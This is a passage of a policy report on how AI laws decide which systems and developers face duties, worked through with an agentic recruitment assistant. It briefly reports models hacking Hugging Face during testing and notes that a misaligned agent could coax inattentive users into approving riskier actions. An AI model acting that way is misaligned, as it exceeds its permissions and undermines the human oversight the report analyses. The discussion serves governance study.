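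Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations to train a model that can run a software project for days without help. The model is below the compute threshold for the presumption, but the Commission could designate it because of that ability. This makes the EU's approach better suited to agents than a compute threshold alone. It also gives officials much more to argue about, because the annex sets no threshold for autonomy. The Commission took ten months to designate ChatGPT as a search engine after OpenAI reported a user count far above a numerical threshold. A designation based on autonomy could easily take longer.

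Some developers set capability thresholds for themselves, specifying in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risks without better safeguards. One such ability is helping people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a possible test in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and the developer measures how much more often those with access succeed. This is a much more direct measure of the danger than a count of operations.

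The results can still be ambiguous. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for weapons risks, though it had not confirmed this. Acting on that uncertainty was sensible, but a law that imposed duties only after a developer had proved the capability would not have covered the model.

Company thresholds are also voluntary in most places, and a company under commercial pressure can rewrite its own. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks but mostly leaves the content to them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes this as trusting companies to design suitable practices while giving public bodies power to check their claims. The arrangement makes good use of the developers' expertise,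 but it depends on the state having people who can check those claims.

METR's time horizons are the best-known direct measure of how much work a model can do alone. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to its results. In simplified form,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time the task takes a person, b controls how steeply success falls with length, and h is the time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 27 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds at three-quarters of nine-hour tasks and nine-tenths of three-hour tasks. A model with a long horizon can therefore still fail fairly often at short jobs.

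In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and on METR's largely software tasks it was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year.

A legislature could use a time horizon as a trigger, but the threshold would need frequent revision. If a law set it at 100 hours and the trend continued, public models would pass it in about seven months, and California's department makes recommendations only once a year. A horizon measured on software tasks is also weak evidence of how well an assistant can judge job applicants, a task with no known correct answers. Finally, METR measures how long a model can work unattended, which may differ from how long an employer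 lets it.

### The perplexity proposal

OpenAI has recently proposed a measure that is more closely connected to capability than compute is, and simpler than a set of tests. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. For a text of n tokens,

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ), and perplexity = e^L,

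where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. L is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 and then 0.25, L is about 1.04 and perplexity is about 2.8. Lower is better.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms and averaged over tokens, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose only from 40% to 47% between GPT-4 and the mathematical model. Small changes in log-perplexity can therefore accompany very large changes in ability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's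 remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A regulator who set a limit of 0.70 would have little idea which abilities it allowed.

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on common limits and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two leaders did not name a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules. The proposal is a suggested agreement among developers and is far from a legal trigger.

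Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's publication of its data and shared Anthropic's own, but raised three objections. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes them in detail. First, pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but Anthropic's composite measure of capability scores them at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but a much lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the stronger o3.

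Kaplan also argues that developers could easily manipulate the measure by adjusting training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Finally, a limit on pretraining alone would lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models depart from what people intended. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

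Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so it has a stake in its criticism. But the first objection rests largely on OpenAI's own numbers. Mowshowitz observes that those numbers show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit based on perplexity would have registered hardly any progress while models learned to reason and to work as agents. Comparisons between companies are even harder because developers split text into tokens differently. A system with longer tokens has to predict more text at a time, so its loss per token can be higher even if the model is equally good.

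Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute. If a developer finds a more efficient way to pretrain a model, its loss and perplexity fall even though the number of operations stays the same. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. Kaplan would keep tracking pretraining loss, but would add the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This combination seems a better basis for a limit, though the last two are considerably harder to measure than compute or loss.

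### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed instead that a law cover the companies that build the most powerful AI, so that regulators would not have to classify every model. The law would identify these companies by a feature such as their yearly spending on AI research and development. The idea resembles entity-based rules for banks. Ball now works at OpenAI, which such a law would cover.

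Ball and Ramakrishnan's main reason is that compute thresholds fit individual models badly now that developers improve models through reasoning and other methods. Kaplan's figures strengthen this argument. If the threshold were, say, $1 billion in yearly spending, Anthropic would be above it whether a particular Claude model took 9 × 10^25 operations or 2 × 10^26. Some risks also come more from a company's conduct than from any one product, such as how well it guards its models against theft and how it uses them internally. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during testing, before any customer had used them for that purpose. A rule that applied only once a model was released could miss this kind of incident, while a rule on the company could also cover its testing.

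A spending threshold would miss dangerous models that companies can build without spending much. The cost of reaching any given capability falls as training methods improve, and the forum users who discussed Kaplan's figures worried about small projects that nobody was monitoring. The threshold would also cover a large company whose AI only recommends films, unless the law defined the relevant spending carefully. A firm near the threshold could move research into an affiliate or a partner, as banks once moved loans into separate vehicles, so the law would have to add up spending across related companies.

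SB 53 already combines the two approaches, since its strictest duties apply only to developers with both a model trained using more than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million. This spares small developers, but a rich company with very efficient models could fall outside the law entirely. A legislature could instead make either condition sufficient. A spending test would then cover large companies, and a compute or capability test would cover a small company with an unusually strong model. Ziosi and colleagues list which companies to cover among the choices California still has to make as it implements its law.

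### The staff assistant under these triggers

The table assumes that the stronger model at stage 4 took more than 10^25 operations to train, as the first model did. "Developer" means the company that trained the model.

| Trigger | Stage 1 | New model at stage 4 | New data and permissions, approvals off (stages 2 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption, above 10^25 operations | Developer has systemic-risk duties | Same duties for the new model | No change |
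| California and New York, above 10^26 operations | Model is below the line | New model is also below it | No change |
| Developer's own capability thresholds | Depends on its tests | Developer tests the new model | No change |
| Rule based on the developer's spending | Developer is covered if it spends enough | No change | No change |

The EU duty applies from stage 1, when the assistant can only answer questions about text that staff paste in. Training the first model took 5 × 10^25 operations, which is five times the European threshold and half the American one. Replacing that model at stage 4 makes the assistant more capable, but its classification under a compute threshold changes only if the new model falls on the other side. With better training methods, the stronger model could even have taken fewer operations to train than the first.

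Annex XIII(e), which mentions autonomy and tools, is for the Commission to use in designating a model as systemic-risk for everyone, based on what the model can generally do. The Commission would not reclassify a model because one employer had connected it to email, and in this case the model is already in the systemic-risk class. The developer's risk management has to take account of the model's autonomous capabilities and of how customers might use it as an agent, so the developer should have considered, in general terms, what could happen when customers let the model act alone. The developer would not have to assess this employer's decision to let the assistant invite applicants without a recruiter reading the emails first.

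## Triggers based on how the system is deployed

Developers test a model before customers set it up, so capability triggers don't respond when a recruiter turns off an approval step. Deployment-based triggers can respond to such changes. They may depend on how many people use a system, what it has permission to do, whether anyone can undo its actions, whether a person approves them, or how long it runs unattended. These factors vary independently, and a regulator can check some much more easily than others.

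### What a regulator could check

User counts are the only one of the five measures that regulators regularly receive, and only some online services report them. The Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users, about a tenth of the EU's population. Such a threshold is simple to state, and companies usually track their users anyway. It makes most sense when the harm grows with the audience, as with disinformation. But a company can choose a favourable counting method or try to stay just below the line, as some American banks did with asset thresholds.

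User counts have a more basic flaw when applied to agents, because the people an agent affects may not be its users. The recruitment team might have ten people, while the assistant compares 30,000 applicants a year, none of whom log in to it. A threshold based on the number of people assessed would suit this assistant better, and the employer already has that number in its recruitment records.

Permissions are fairly easy to check if an authority knows which employer to ask. Reversibility is harder to check because software logs rarely show whether someone can undo an action. In recruitment, the most serious mistake may be that the assistant never invites a suitable applicant, which leaves no action in the log to reverse.

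A vendor's log can show whether the approval step was on and when someone pressed the button. The log may also record running time, but this can mislead, because at stage 5 the assistant might finish its work in ten minutes each morning while nobody looks at the results for days. The time since a person last checked, or the number of actions since then, would be a better measure.

| Fact | Who holds the data | Main difficulty |
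|---|---|---|
| Number of users | Vendor | Leaves out people who are affected but don't use the system |
| Permissions | Employer, vendor and connected services | One broad permission, such as browser access, covers many actions |
| Reversibility | Usually nobody | Depends on the action and how soon someone notices a mistake |
| Human approval | Vendor, sometimes the employer | A click doesn't prove that anyone read the email |
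| Time unattended | Vendor or whoever runs the agent | Many short runs can pass without a check |

### Levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose five levels of autonomy based on the user's role. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the agent's log and press an emergency stop but can't otherwise change what it does. A law could combine approval and supervision into a single level.

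The recruiters only roughly fit these roles. At stage 4 they resemble approvers, but they also start each task. At stage 5 they are almost observers, but they can still rewrite the assistant's standing instructions. A law that imposed heavier duties at level 5 would have to specify whether the power to rewrite those instructions is enough to keep the assistant at level 4.

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, tools and environment. Evaluators would first let the agent work without help and place it at level 5 if it completed enough tasks. Otherwise they would add approvals, then advice and so on, until it succeeded. This procedure is in tension with the paper's argument that autonomy is separate from capability. A weak agent that never asked for help would fail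 the first round and receive a lower level, even if its users left it unsupervised.

Other scales produce different results. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades agents by how much the model controls the program's execution. Its top level is for agents that write and run their own code, and it argues that developers should not build agents with complete freedom to do this. The assistant is probably at the same level on this scale at stages 4 and 5, because the model chooses the steps in both and only the approvals differ.

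The same words can refer to different levels in different schemes. *Defining AI Agents* describes a scheme by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, these roles belong to the user, who is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3. A contract that allowed "level 3 agents" without naming the scheme would be ambiguous.

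### Singapore's framework

Singapore's guidance treats access and autonomy separately. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched the first version in January 2026, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) calls it the world's first framework written specifically for AI agents. The current version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) dates from May, was updated in June, and reflects feedback from more than 60 companies. It guides organisations that deploy agents but doesn't create legal categories.

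In the framework, an agent's "action-space" is the range of actions open to it, which depends on its tools and permissions. Its autonomy depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. Control of a computer and browser greatly enlarges an agent's action-space.

IMDA assesses risk by how bad a mistake would be and how likely it is. Access to sensitive data and irreversible actions make mistakes worse, while autonomy and complex tasks make them more likely. In an example that fits the staff assistant almost exactly, an agent that schedules meetings can easily reschedule them, but one that emails people outside the organisation can't undo a mistake so easily. IMDA recommends human approval for irreversible or high-stakes actions and for unusual behaviour. It also prefers technical controls to written instructions, which an agent may not follow.

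A case study in the framework applies this to individual actions. Dayos, a software company, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. An employer could likewise let the staff assistant book interviews alone but still require a recruiter to approve the emails.

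Classifying each action separately is more precise than assigning one category to the whole assistant, but it depends on judging each action well. Dayos, for example, counts access requests as fully reversible. An engineer can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but the employee may already have copied the files.

### Driving automation

Car regulators have used autonomy levels for about a decade. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, defines six levels, from 0 to 5. A Level 2 feature steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the car drives itself in limited conditions, and a person must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car can reach a safe stop without help but drives itself only in certain conditions, while a Level 5 car can drive wherever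 a typical driver could. The line between Levels 2 and 3 matters most legally. California, for example, requires permits for testing cars at Level 3 and above.

A feature's level depends on what its maker designed it to do, because no set of tests can conclusively establish it. A Level 3 feature is still Level 3 even if the person behind the wheel falls asleep. The *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* notes that classifying a feature correctly requires the manufacturer's description of proper use. The United States adopted this approach in 2016 by making manufacturers responsible for determining the level, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, would review the choice and advise a manufacturer if it disagreed.

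Relying on design intent makes sense because people need to know before they set off whether they are responsible for watching the road, and they couldn't know this if the level changed with their behaviour. But relying on intent also allows a feature to grow a great deal without changing category.

In 2015, Tesla's software could keep a car in its lane on a highway, and by late 2020 some owners were testing a version that handled city streets. Tesla told California's motor vehicle department that the city version was still Level 2, so the state's permit rules for autonomous cars didn't apply. The department accepted this at first, then said in January 2022 that it was reconsidering.

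NHTSA meanwhile used its power over safety defects, which applies at every level of automation. In 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because their software could break traffic laws, such as by rolling through stop signs. It later recalled some two million because the software's checks on drivers' attention were too weak. Tesla addressed both problems with software updates. In October 2025 NHTSA opened another investigation, covering about 2.88 million cars, after reports that the software ran red lights and entered oncoming lanes, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026).

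Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, as sold to American drivers, was still Level 2 in August 2026. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* notes that those owners remain responsible for the car at all times. In September a congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). NHTSA is also reviewing a petition that accuses Tesla's Robotaxis of speeding in school zones. The agency puts that fleet at about 1,000 vehicles (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*).

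Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving to Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading, according to Lambert's *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026). Moon connects the change to Tesla's efforts to win approval in more countries in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is now called Assisted Driving in Europe* (2026). EU member states may vote on the system on 15 December, according to a *Q&A* (2026) from ETSC, a road safety group in Brussels. The new name describes the driver's role better, but it doesn't ensure that drivers watch the road.

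Regulators also depend on the manufacturer for much of the evidence. Popa writes that Tesla asked for the safety file supporting a European approval to be kept sealed. Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was engaged when one of its cars crossed a median and killed a man, but the published record was redacted (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*).

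An AI law could easily repeat this experience. If it accepted a vendor's statement that "a recruiter reviews every email", the trigger would depend on the vendor's description, much as the EU's test of intended purpose does. The employer could then stop supervising the system without changing its category. Supervision would also be harder to check than in a car, where a camera can at least watch the driver's eyes.

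### Scoring the staff assistant

A numerical score can combine several deployment facts. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose one for agents in financial institutions:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the impact of a mistake, from 1 to 10. A is autonomy, from 1 if a person approves every action to 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. T adds up the agent's tools, each weighted by how much damage it could do. A read-only tool counts for 0.5 if it reads internal data and 1 if it reads external data. A tool that makes changes counts for 2.5 if they are reversible and 5 if they are irreversible. T can't exceed 20, so the highest possible score is 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 enter the highest tier, and those below 15.2 enter the lowest.

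For the assistant, web search adds 1 to T, company files and recruitment records add 0.5 each, the calendar adds 2.5 and email adds 5. Scoring impact requires more judgement. The paper gives 1 to simple information retrieval, 5 to recommendations for a human decision-maker, and 10 to direct control of a trading or credit system without human confirmation. The table uses assumed values between these benchmarks for stages 4 and 5, and counts a staff member's request as approval at stages 2 and 3.

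| Stage | Impact (I) | Autonomy (A) | Tools (T) | Score (R) | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | Lowest |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.8 | Lowest |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 9.5 | 7.4 | Lowest |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 9.5 | 27.8 | Middle |

The score nearly quadruples when the recruiters turn off approvals, but it hardly changes at stage 3, when the assistant begins to compare applicants and enters the EU's high-risk category.

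If the assessor rated impact at 9 instead of 8 at stage 5, the score would rise to 30.8 and the assistant would enter the highest tier, which requires tests against malicious instructions and at least 500 samples of its reasoning. The benchmarks can't determine whether unsupervised recruitment deserves an 8 or a 9. Under the paper's scheme, the head of the business unit, who has an obvious reason to prefer an 8, proposes the rating, and the chief risk officer countersigns it.

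A one-point change in impact moves the score by 0.6 × A, which is 0.6 points at stage 4 and 3 points at stage 5. The formula is therefore most sensitive to judgements about impact when people supervise the system least.

Narayanan and Nagaraj also say that a large number of tools can never raise an agent's tier by itself. This is true for an agent with little impact or autonomy, since tools can contribute at most 8 points, but not for an agent whose score is just below a cut-off. For example, four more read-only connections to internal data would raise the assistant's score at stage 5 from 27.8 to 28.6, just enough for the highest tier. The weights and cut-offs come from a simulation of 17 invented agents, so a regulator would have to calibrate them against real incidents before relying on them.

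Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, avoid adding risks together in this way. They score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, memory and data sensitivity. A single 3, or a level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, puts the agent in the high-risk tier, however low its other scores are.

Under ARC, the assistant is at least medium-risk at stage 2 because it reads internal files. It becomes high-risk by stage 3 because applicants' records are regulated data. Turning off approvals at stage 5 then doesn't change the tier. ARC's tier therefore reflects the sensitive use early but not the later loss of supervision, while roughly the opposite is true of the formula.

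ARC also depends on judgement, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Their rubric gives a score of 3 to agents with full authority to carry out transactions, but their own example gives a 1 to agents that make purchases and payments, which leaves those agents at medium risk. A vendor that wants a lower tier could probably score its agent the same way.

### Continuous measures and legal lines

An assessor calculates these scores at one moment, so they can go out of date even if the settings stay the same. *Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) proposes tracking systems continuously along three dimensions: who has the authority to decide, how independently the system operates, and who is accountable for the result. Its example is a medical tool that officially only advises. If doctors almost never overrule the tool, it has gained much of the authority to decide, although nobody changed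 its permissions.

The same could happen at stage 4. Suppose recruiters reject ten of the assistant's 115 draft invitations a day in January but only one a day by June. A category that depends on whether a person approves each email would not change. A record of how often recruiters overrule the assistant would at least give the employer a reason to investigate. The employer might find that the recruiters had stopped reading the drafts, or that the drafts had improved.

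The main objection is that legal duties need defined thresholds. A vendor has to know whether its product is high-risk and therefore needs a conformity assessment, and a court has to decide whether a firm broke the law. Engin and Hand largely agree. They call categories essential for decisions and warn that rules that change too often create uncertainty. They propose keeping legal categories such as the AI Act's risk levels, basing the thresholds on continuous measurements, and adjusting oversight within each category.

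Engin and Hand compare this to lenders, which score borrowers on a continuous scale and move the cut-off as the economy changes. The comparison is only partly apt, because a lender that moves its cut-off changes only its own decisions, whereas a regulator changes the duties of firms that may already have designed their products. Continuous measures seem better suited to deciding how much of a duty applies. For example, a law could require human review of all the assistant's decisions above a fixed threshold and, below it, of a sample that grows with the number of applicants. Engin and Hand also concede that there is no standard way to measure the three dimensions.

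### Approvals for show and divided tasks

If a trigger depends on human approval, an employer can keep the approval step but stop paying attention to what it approves. Feng and colleagues call this rubber-stamping and say that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade inattentive users to approve riskier actions. IMDA suggests monitoring response times as well as how often people overrule the agent. A recruiter who approves 115 emails in four minutes, or about two seconds each, is almost certainly not reading them.

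A vendor could defeat a simple timing rule by adding a ten-second delay to the button. A better check, though more work, would be to test the supervision directly. The employer would slip a few faulty drafts into the queue, such as an invitation to an applicant without the required licence, and count how many the recruiters catch.

An employer could also divide the work among several agents. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* warns that firms may split up high-risk systems to avoid regulatory thresholds, though it offers no data on how often this happens. For example, one agent might compare applicants and pass a list to another, which sends the emails and books the interviews. If their owners rate the agents' impact separately, at 4 and 3, the agents score 12.8 and 12.0 on Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula. Both scores are in the lowest tier, although together the agents do the same work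 as the assistant at stage 5.

ARC handles this split better because it gives a group of agents the highest tier of any member. The agent that reads applicants' records is high-risk, so the pair is too. But regulators can't simply treat splitting a system as evasion, because there are good security reasons to do it. IMDA recommends several agents with narrow roles over one with unrestricted access.

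The more practical remedy is to score linked agents together, as the Commission's draft guidelines do by assessing joint output. Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme already requires a map of which agents use each other's results, but uses it only to block agents that depend on one that has failed a test. If the assessor also used the map to score each chain as one system, with the original impact of 8, the two recruitment agents would again score 27.8.

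## Reclassifying a system that has changed

Once a trigger shows that a system has changed, somebody has to work out who owes which duties. The EU AI Act has two main rules for this. If a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", it needs a new conformity assessment. Anyone who gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose makes it a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. Both rules depend on comparing the system with an earlier version or purpose, but for a general assistant there may be little to compare with.

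### When a high-risk system needs a new assessment

Under Article 3(23), a change after launch is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the assessed purpose. A provider that expects to replace its language model twice a year can therefore describe these replacements in its first assessment, along with the tests each new model must pass. A replacement that passes is then a routine update, but it may be a substantial modification if the provider assessed only the original model.

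*Recital 128* on the European Commission's AI Act site covers changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. This is broader than the article's wording. Under either wording, the provider would usually have to test the changed system to find out whether the change affects compliance.

A substantially modified system counts as a new one. The European Commission's *Article 43* page, which predates the July 2026 amendments, says the system needs a new assessment even if only the current customer continues to use it. An employer therefore can't avoid the assessment by keeping a modified assistant in-house.

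For recruitment and most other listed uses, providers carry out the assessment themselves. They don't have to repeat tests on aspects the change doesn't affect, according to the Commission's general handbook on product rules. Medical devices often need an outside assessment, which is much slower. In Spain this has taken 6 to 12 months on average and can now take 18, according to the country's AI supervisor, AESIA.

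### When the customer becomes the provider

According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, an employer, reseller or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original vendor then stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider. Since July 2026, the Act has specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing.

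The vendor owes none of this help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. In our example, if the vendor excluded high-risk uses and the recruiters start to compare applicants anyway at stage 3, the employer becomes the provider. It must then document and assess software that it did not build, perhaps without the vendor's help.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points to another duty that might require a vendor to help. Suppliers of components for a high-risk system must agree in writing on the assistance they will give, and this duty has no exception for vendors that prohibited high-risk use. It is unclear whether such a vendor could still owe help under it.

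Schnurr also notes that the Act does not appear to require a customer to tell the original vendor about a modification. A vendor with thousands of customers may have no other way to find out. The new provider must register its system in an EU database, but recruiters who don't realise their employer has become a provider won't register it.

A separate test applies to changes in the underlying model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses a threshold of one-third of the original training compute, above which a firm that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. For the assistant's first model, the threshold is about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. Connecting the model to email requires no training, so the employer's changes fall far below it.

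### Older systems and wrong classifications

The Act is more lenient toward systems already in use. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, a system that went on the market before the high-risk rules took effect has to follow them only if its design later changes significantly. For listed uses, the cut-off is 2 December 2027. A recital in Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act also mentions changes of purpose, and treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they change.

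Suppose one private employer starts using a high-risk recruitment tool in November 2027 and another starts using a newly launched one in January 2028. The second tool must meet the AI Act's requirements immediately, while the first can probably stay outside them until it changes significantly. This spares firms from suddenly having to withdraw working products, but it also gives them a reason to launch early and put off improvements. When Congress let owners keep their nonbank banks in 1987, it capped the banks' growth, but the AI Act doesn't limit how many applicants an older tool can assess.

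A provider may also have put its system in the wrong category from the start. The European Commission's *Article 80* lets a national authority re-examine a system whose provider claimed an Article 6(3) exception, such as the one for preparatory tasks. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it sets a deadline for the provider to comply. A provider that made an honest mistake faces a fine only if it misses the deadline, but one that misclassified the system to avoid the rules can be fined even if it complies in time.

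This procedure doesn't expressly cover a provider that claims its product has no listed use. An authority could still use its general powers to demand documents, but it would first need a reason to look into the product.

### Changes to a hiring tool

Schnurr tests the rules on several invented cases. The paper is part of a series by CERRE, a Brussels think tank, produced with support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. CERRE states that the views are the author's own.

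In one case, a retailer buys a high-risk tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer later uses the tool to choose employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. If the first assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely to count as a substantial modification, because they add a different listed use as well as new data and functions. The retailer would then become the provider.

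Schnurr's smaller variations are much harder to classify.

| Change | Why it may be routine | Why it may be substantial |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies | Same software and kind of use | The vendor assessed it only for entry-level shop jobs |
| Retailer retrains it on the last year's applications | Same kind of data | Performance may shift between demographic groups |
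| Retailer adjusts the scoring and lowers the shortlist cut-off | The vendor supplied these settings | Different applicants reach the shortlist |
| Vendor replaces the underlying model | The vendor may have planned for it | Accuracy changes significantly |

Lowering the cut-off can affect compliance even though it lets more applicants through. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women pass the original cut-off. The retailer then lowers it without changing the software or its training data, and 80 men and 56 women pass. More women reach the shortlist, but their pass rate falls from 80% of the men's rate to 70%.

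The answer in each case depends heavily on what the vendor covered in its first assessment. Schnurr describes the scope of that assessment as a strategic choice, because a broad assessment costs more at the start and a narrow one leaves more reassessment for later. A vendor might be tempted to describe many future changes but test few of them, especially since no outside body checks the assessment of a recruitment tool.

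Schnurr wants official guidance to include examples of changes that do and don't count, grouped by whether they affect the model, the surrounding system, its safeguards or the way people supervise it. Supervision is important here because turning off approvals at stage 5 could require a new assessment, even though the recruitment assistant stays in the same category.

The paper also warns that too broad a definition could discourage firms from improving their systems. Software companies, including some of CERRE's members, would benefit from a narrow definition, but the concern is reasonable. A vendor that had to reassess its whole product after every small correction might leave known faults unfixed.

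Small updates can add up, however. Suppose a vendor allows accuracy to fall by up to two points in an update, and six updates each reduce it by one point. Every update passes when the vendor compares it with the previous version, but the tool is now six points less accurate than the version the vendor originally assessed. Schnurr suggests that regulators consider a periodic check on the combined effect, but acknowledges that this would add to the compliance burden.

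### A planned update that affects other systems

In another of Schnurr's cases, a hospital uses four high-risk systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery. An anaesthesia system and a ward alarm system use that estimate, and a fourth system uses the alarm system's output to help manage beds and discharges. Each system has passed its own assessment.

The first vendor then recalibrates its risk estimates on newer patient data, which makes them more accurate for elderly people. The vendor planned the update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the alarm system uses tighter thresholds for high-risk patients than for everyone else, and its vendor tested those thresholds with the old estimates.

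Suppose the update moves 60 of every 1,000 patients from the high-risk group to the low-risk group. These patients may in fact be safer than the rest of the high-risk group, but still sicker than the low-risk patients on whom the vendor tested the looser thresholds. The alarm system could therefore miss more emergencies even though nobody has changed it.

The Act defines a modification as a change to a particular system, but here the problem comes from the connection between systems. Schnurr asks how to divide responsibility but does not answer the question. The hospital is probably best placed to notice the problem because it can see the whole chain. It would still need advance notice from the first vendor and enough information from the others to test the four systems together.

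### An assistant with no assessed baseline

Schnurr also considers general-purpose assistants. If a company uses one to build a tool that ranks CVs, Article 25(1)(c) clearly makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. It is less clear whether the company becomes a provider if it gives the assistant to all its staff and some people in the personnel department use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. A very low threshold for such use would turn many ordinary employers into providers, while a high one would let a company use an assistant for much of its recruitment without formally adopting a recruitment tool.

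The provider then adds agentic features, so the assistant can plan its own work and use other software. It may start to contribute to high-risk decisions even though nobody deployed it for that purpose. For example, it may use employees' appraisals to score them when it produces the warehouse manager's rota.

The substantial-modification rule helps little here because the assistant was not high-risk and so never had a conformity assessment. An assessor of the hiring tool can look up its tested purpose, data and performance, and ask whether the provider foresaw the change. The assistant may have only marketing materials and a user guide, which might list its features but won't cover how accurately it should compare applicants or how a person should supervise it.

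Article 25(1)(c) applies only if somebody modifies the system's intended purpose, though it doesn't require an earlier assessment. An assistant that opens a personnel file doesn't change the purpose its provider has stated. One could hold the vendor responsible for adding the planning feature, but it may have prohibited employment decisions and have no access to the customer's logs. The employer could also be responsible because it gave the assistant access to the files, although the manager asked only for a rota. Schnurr concludes that the article is poorly suited to purposes that emerge from a system's own behaviour.

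The Commission's draft guidelines on classification would close part of this gap, because an assistant sold for any use would need an assessment from the start, and that assessment would serve as the baseline. The gap would remain for vendors that clearly exclude high-risk uses.

Article 96 of the AI Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). The Commission lists both among its planned guidelines in a notice reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but it does not appear to have published a draft of either by early December 2026. AESIA's guide has a section on substantial modification that mostly restates the Act.

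### Drift that nobody can trace

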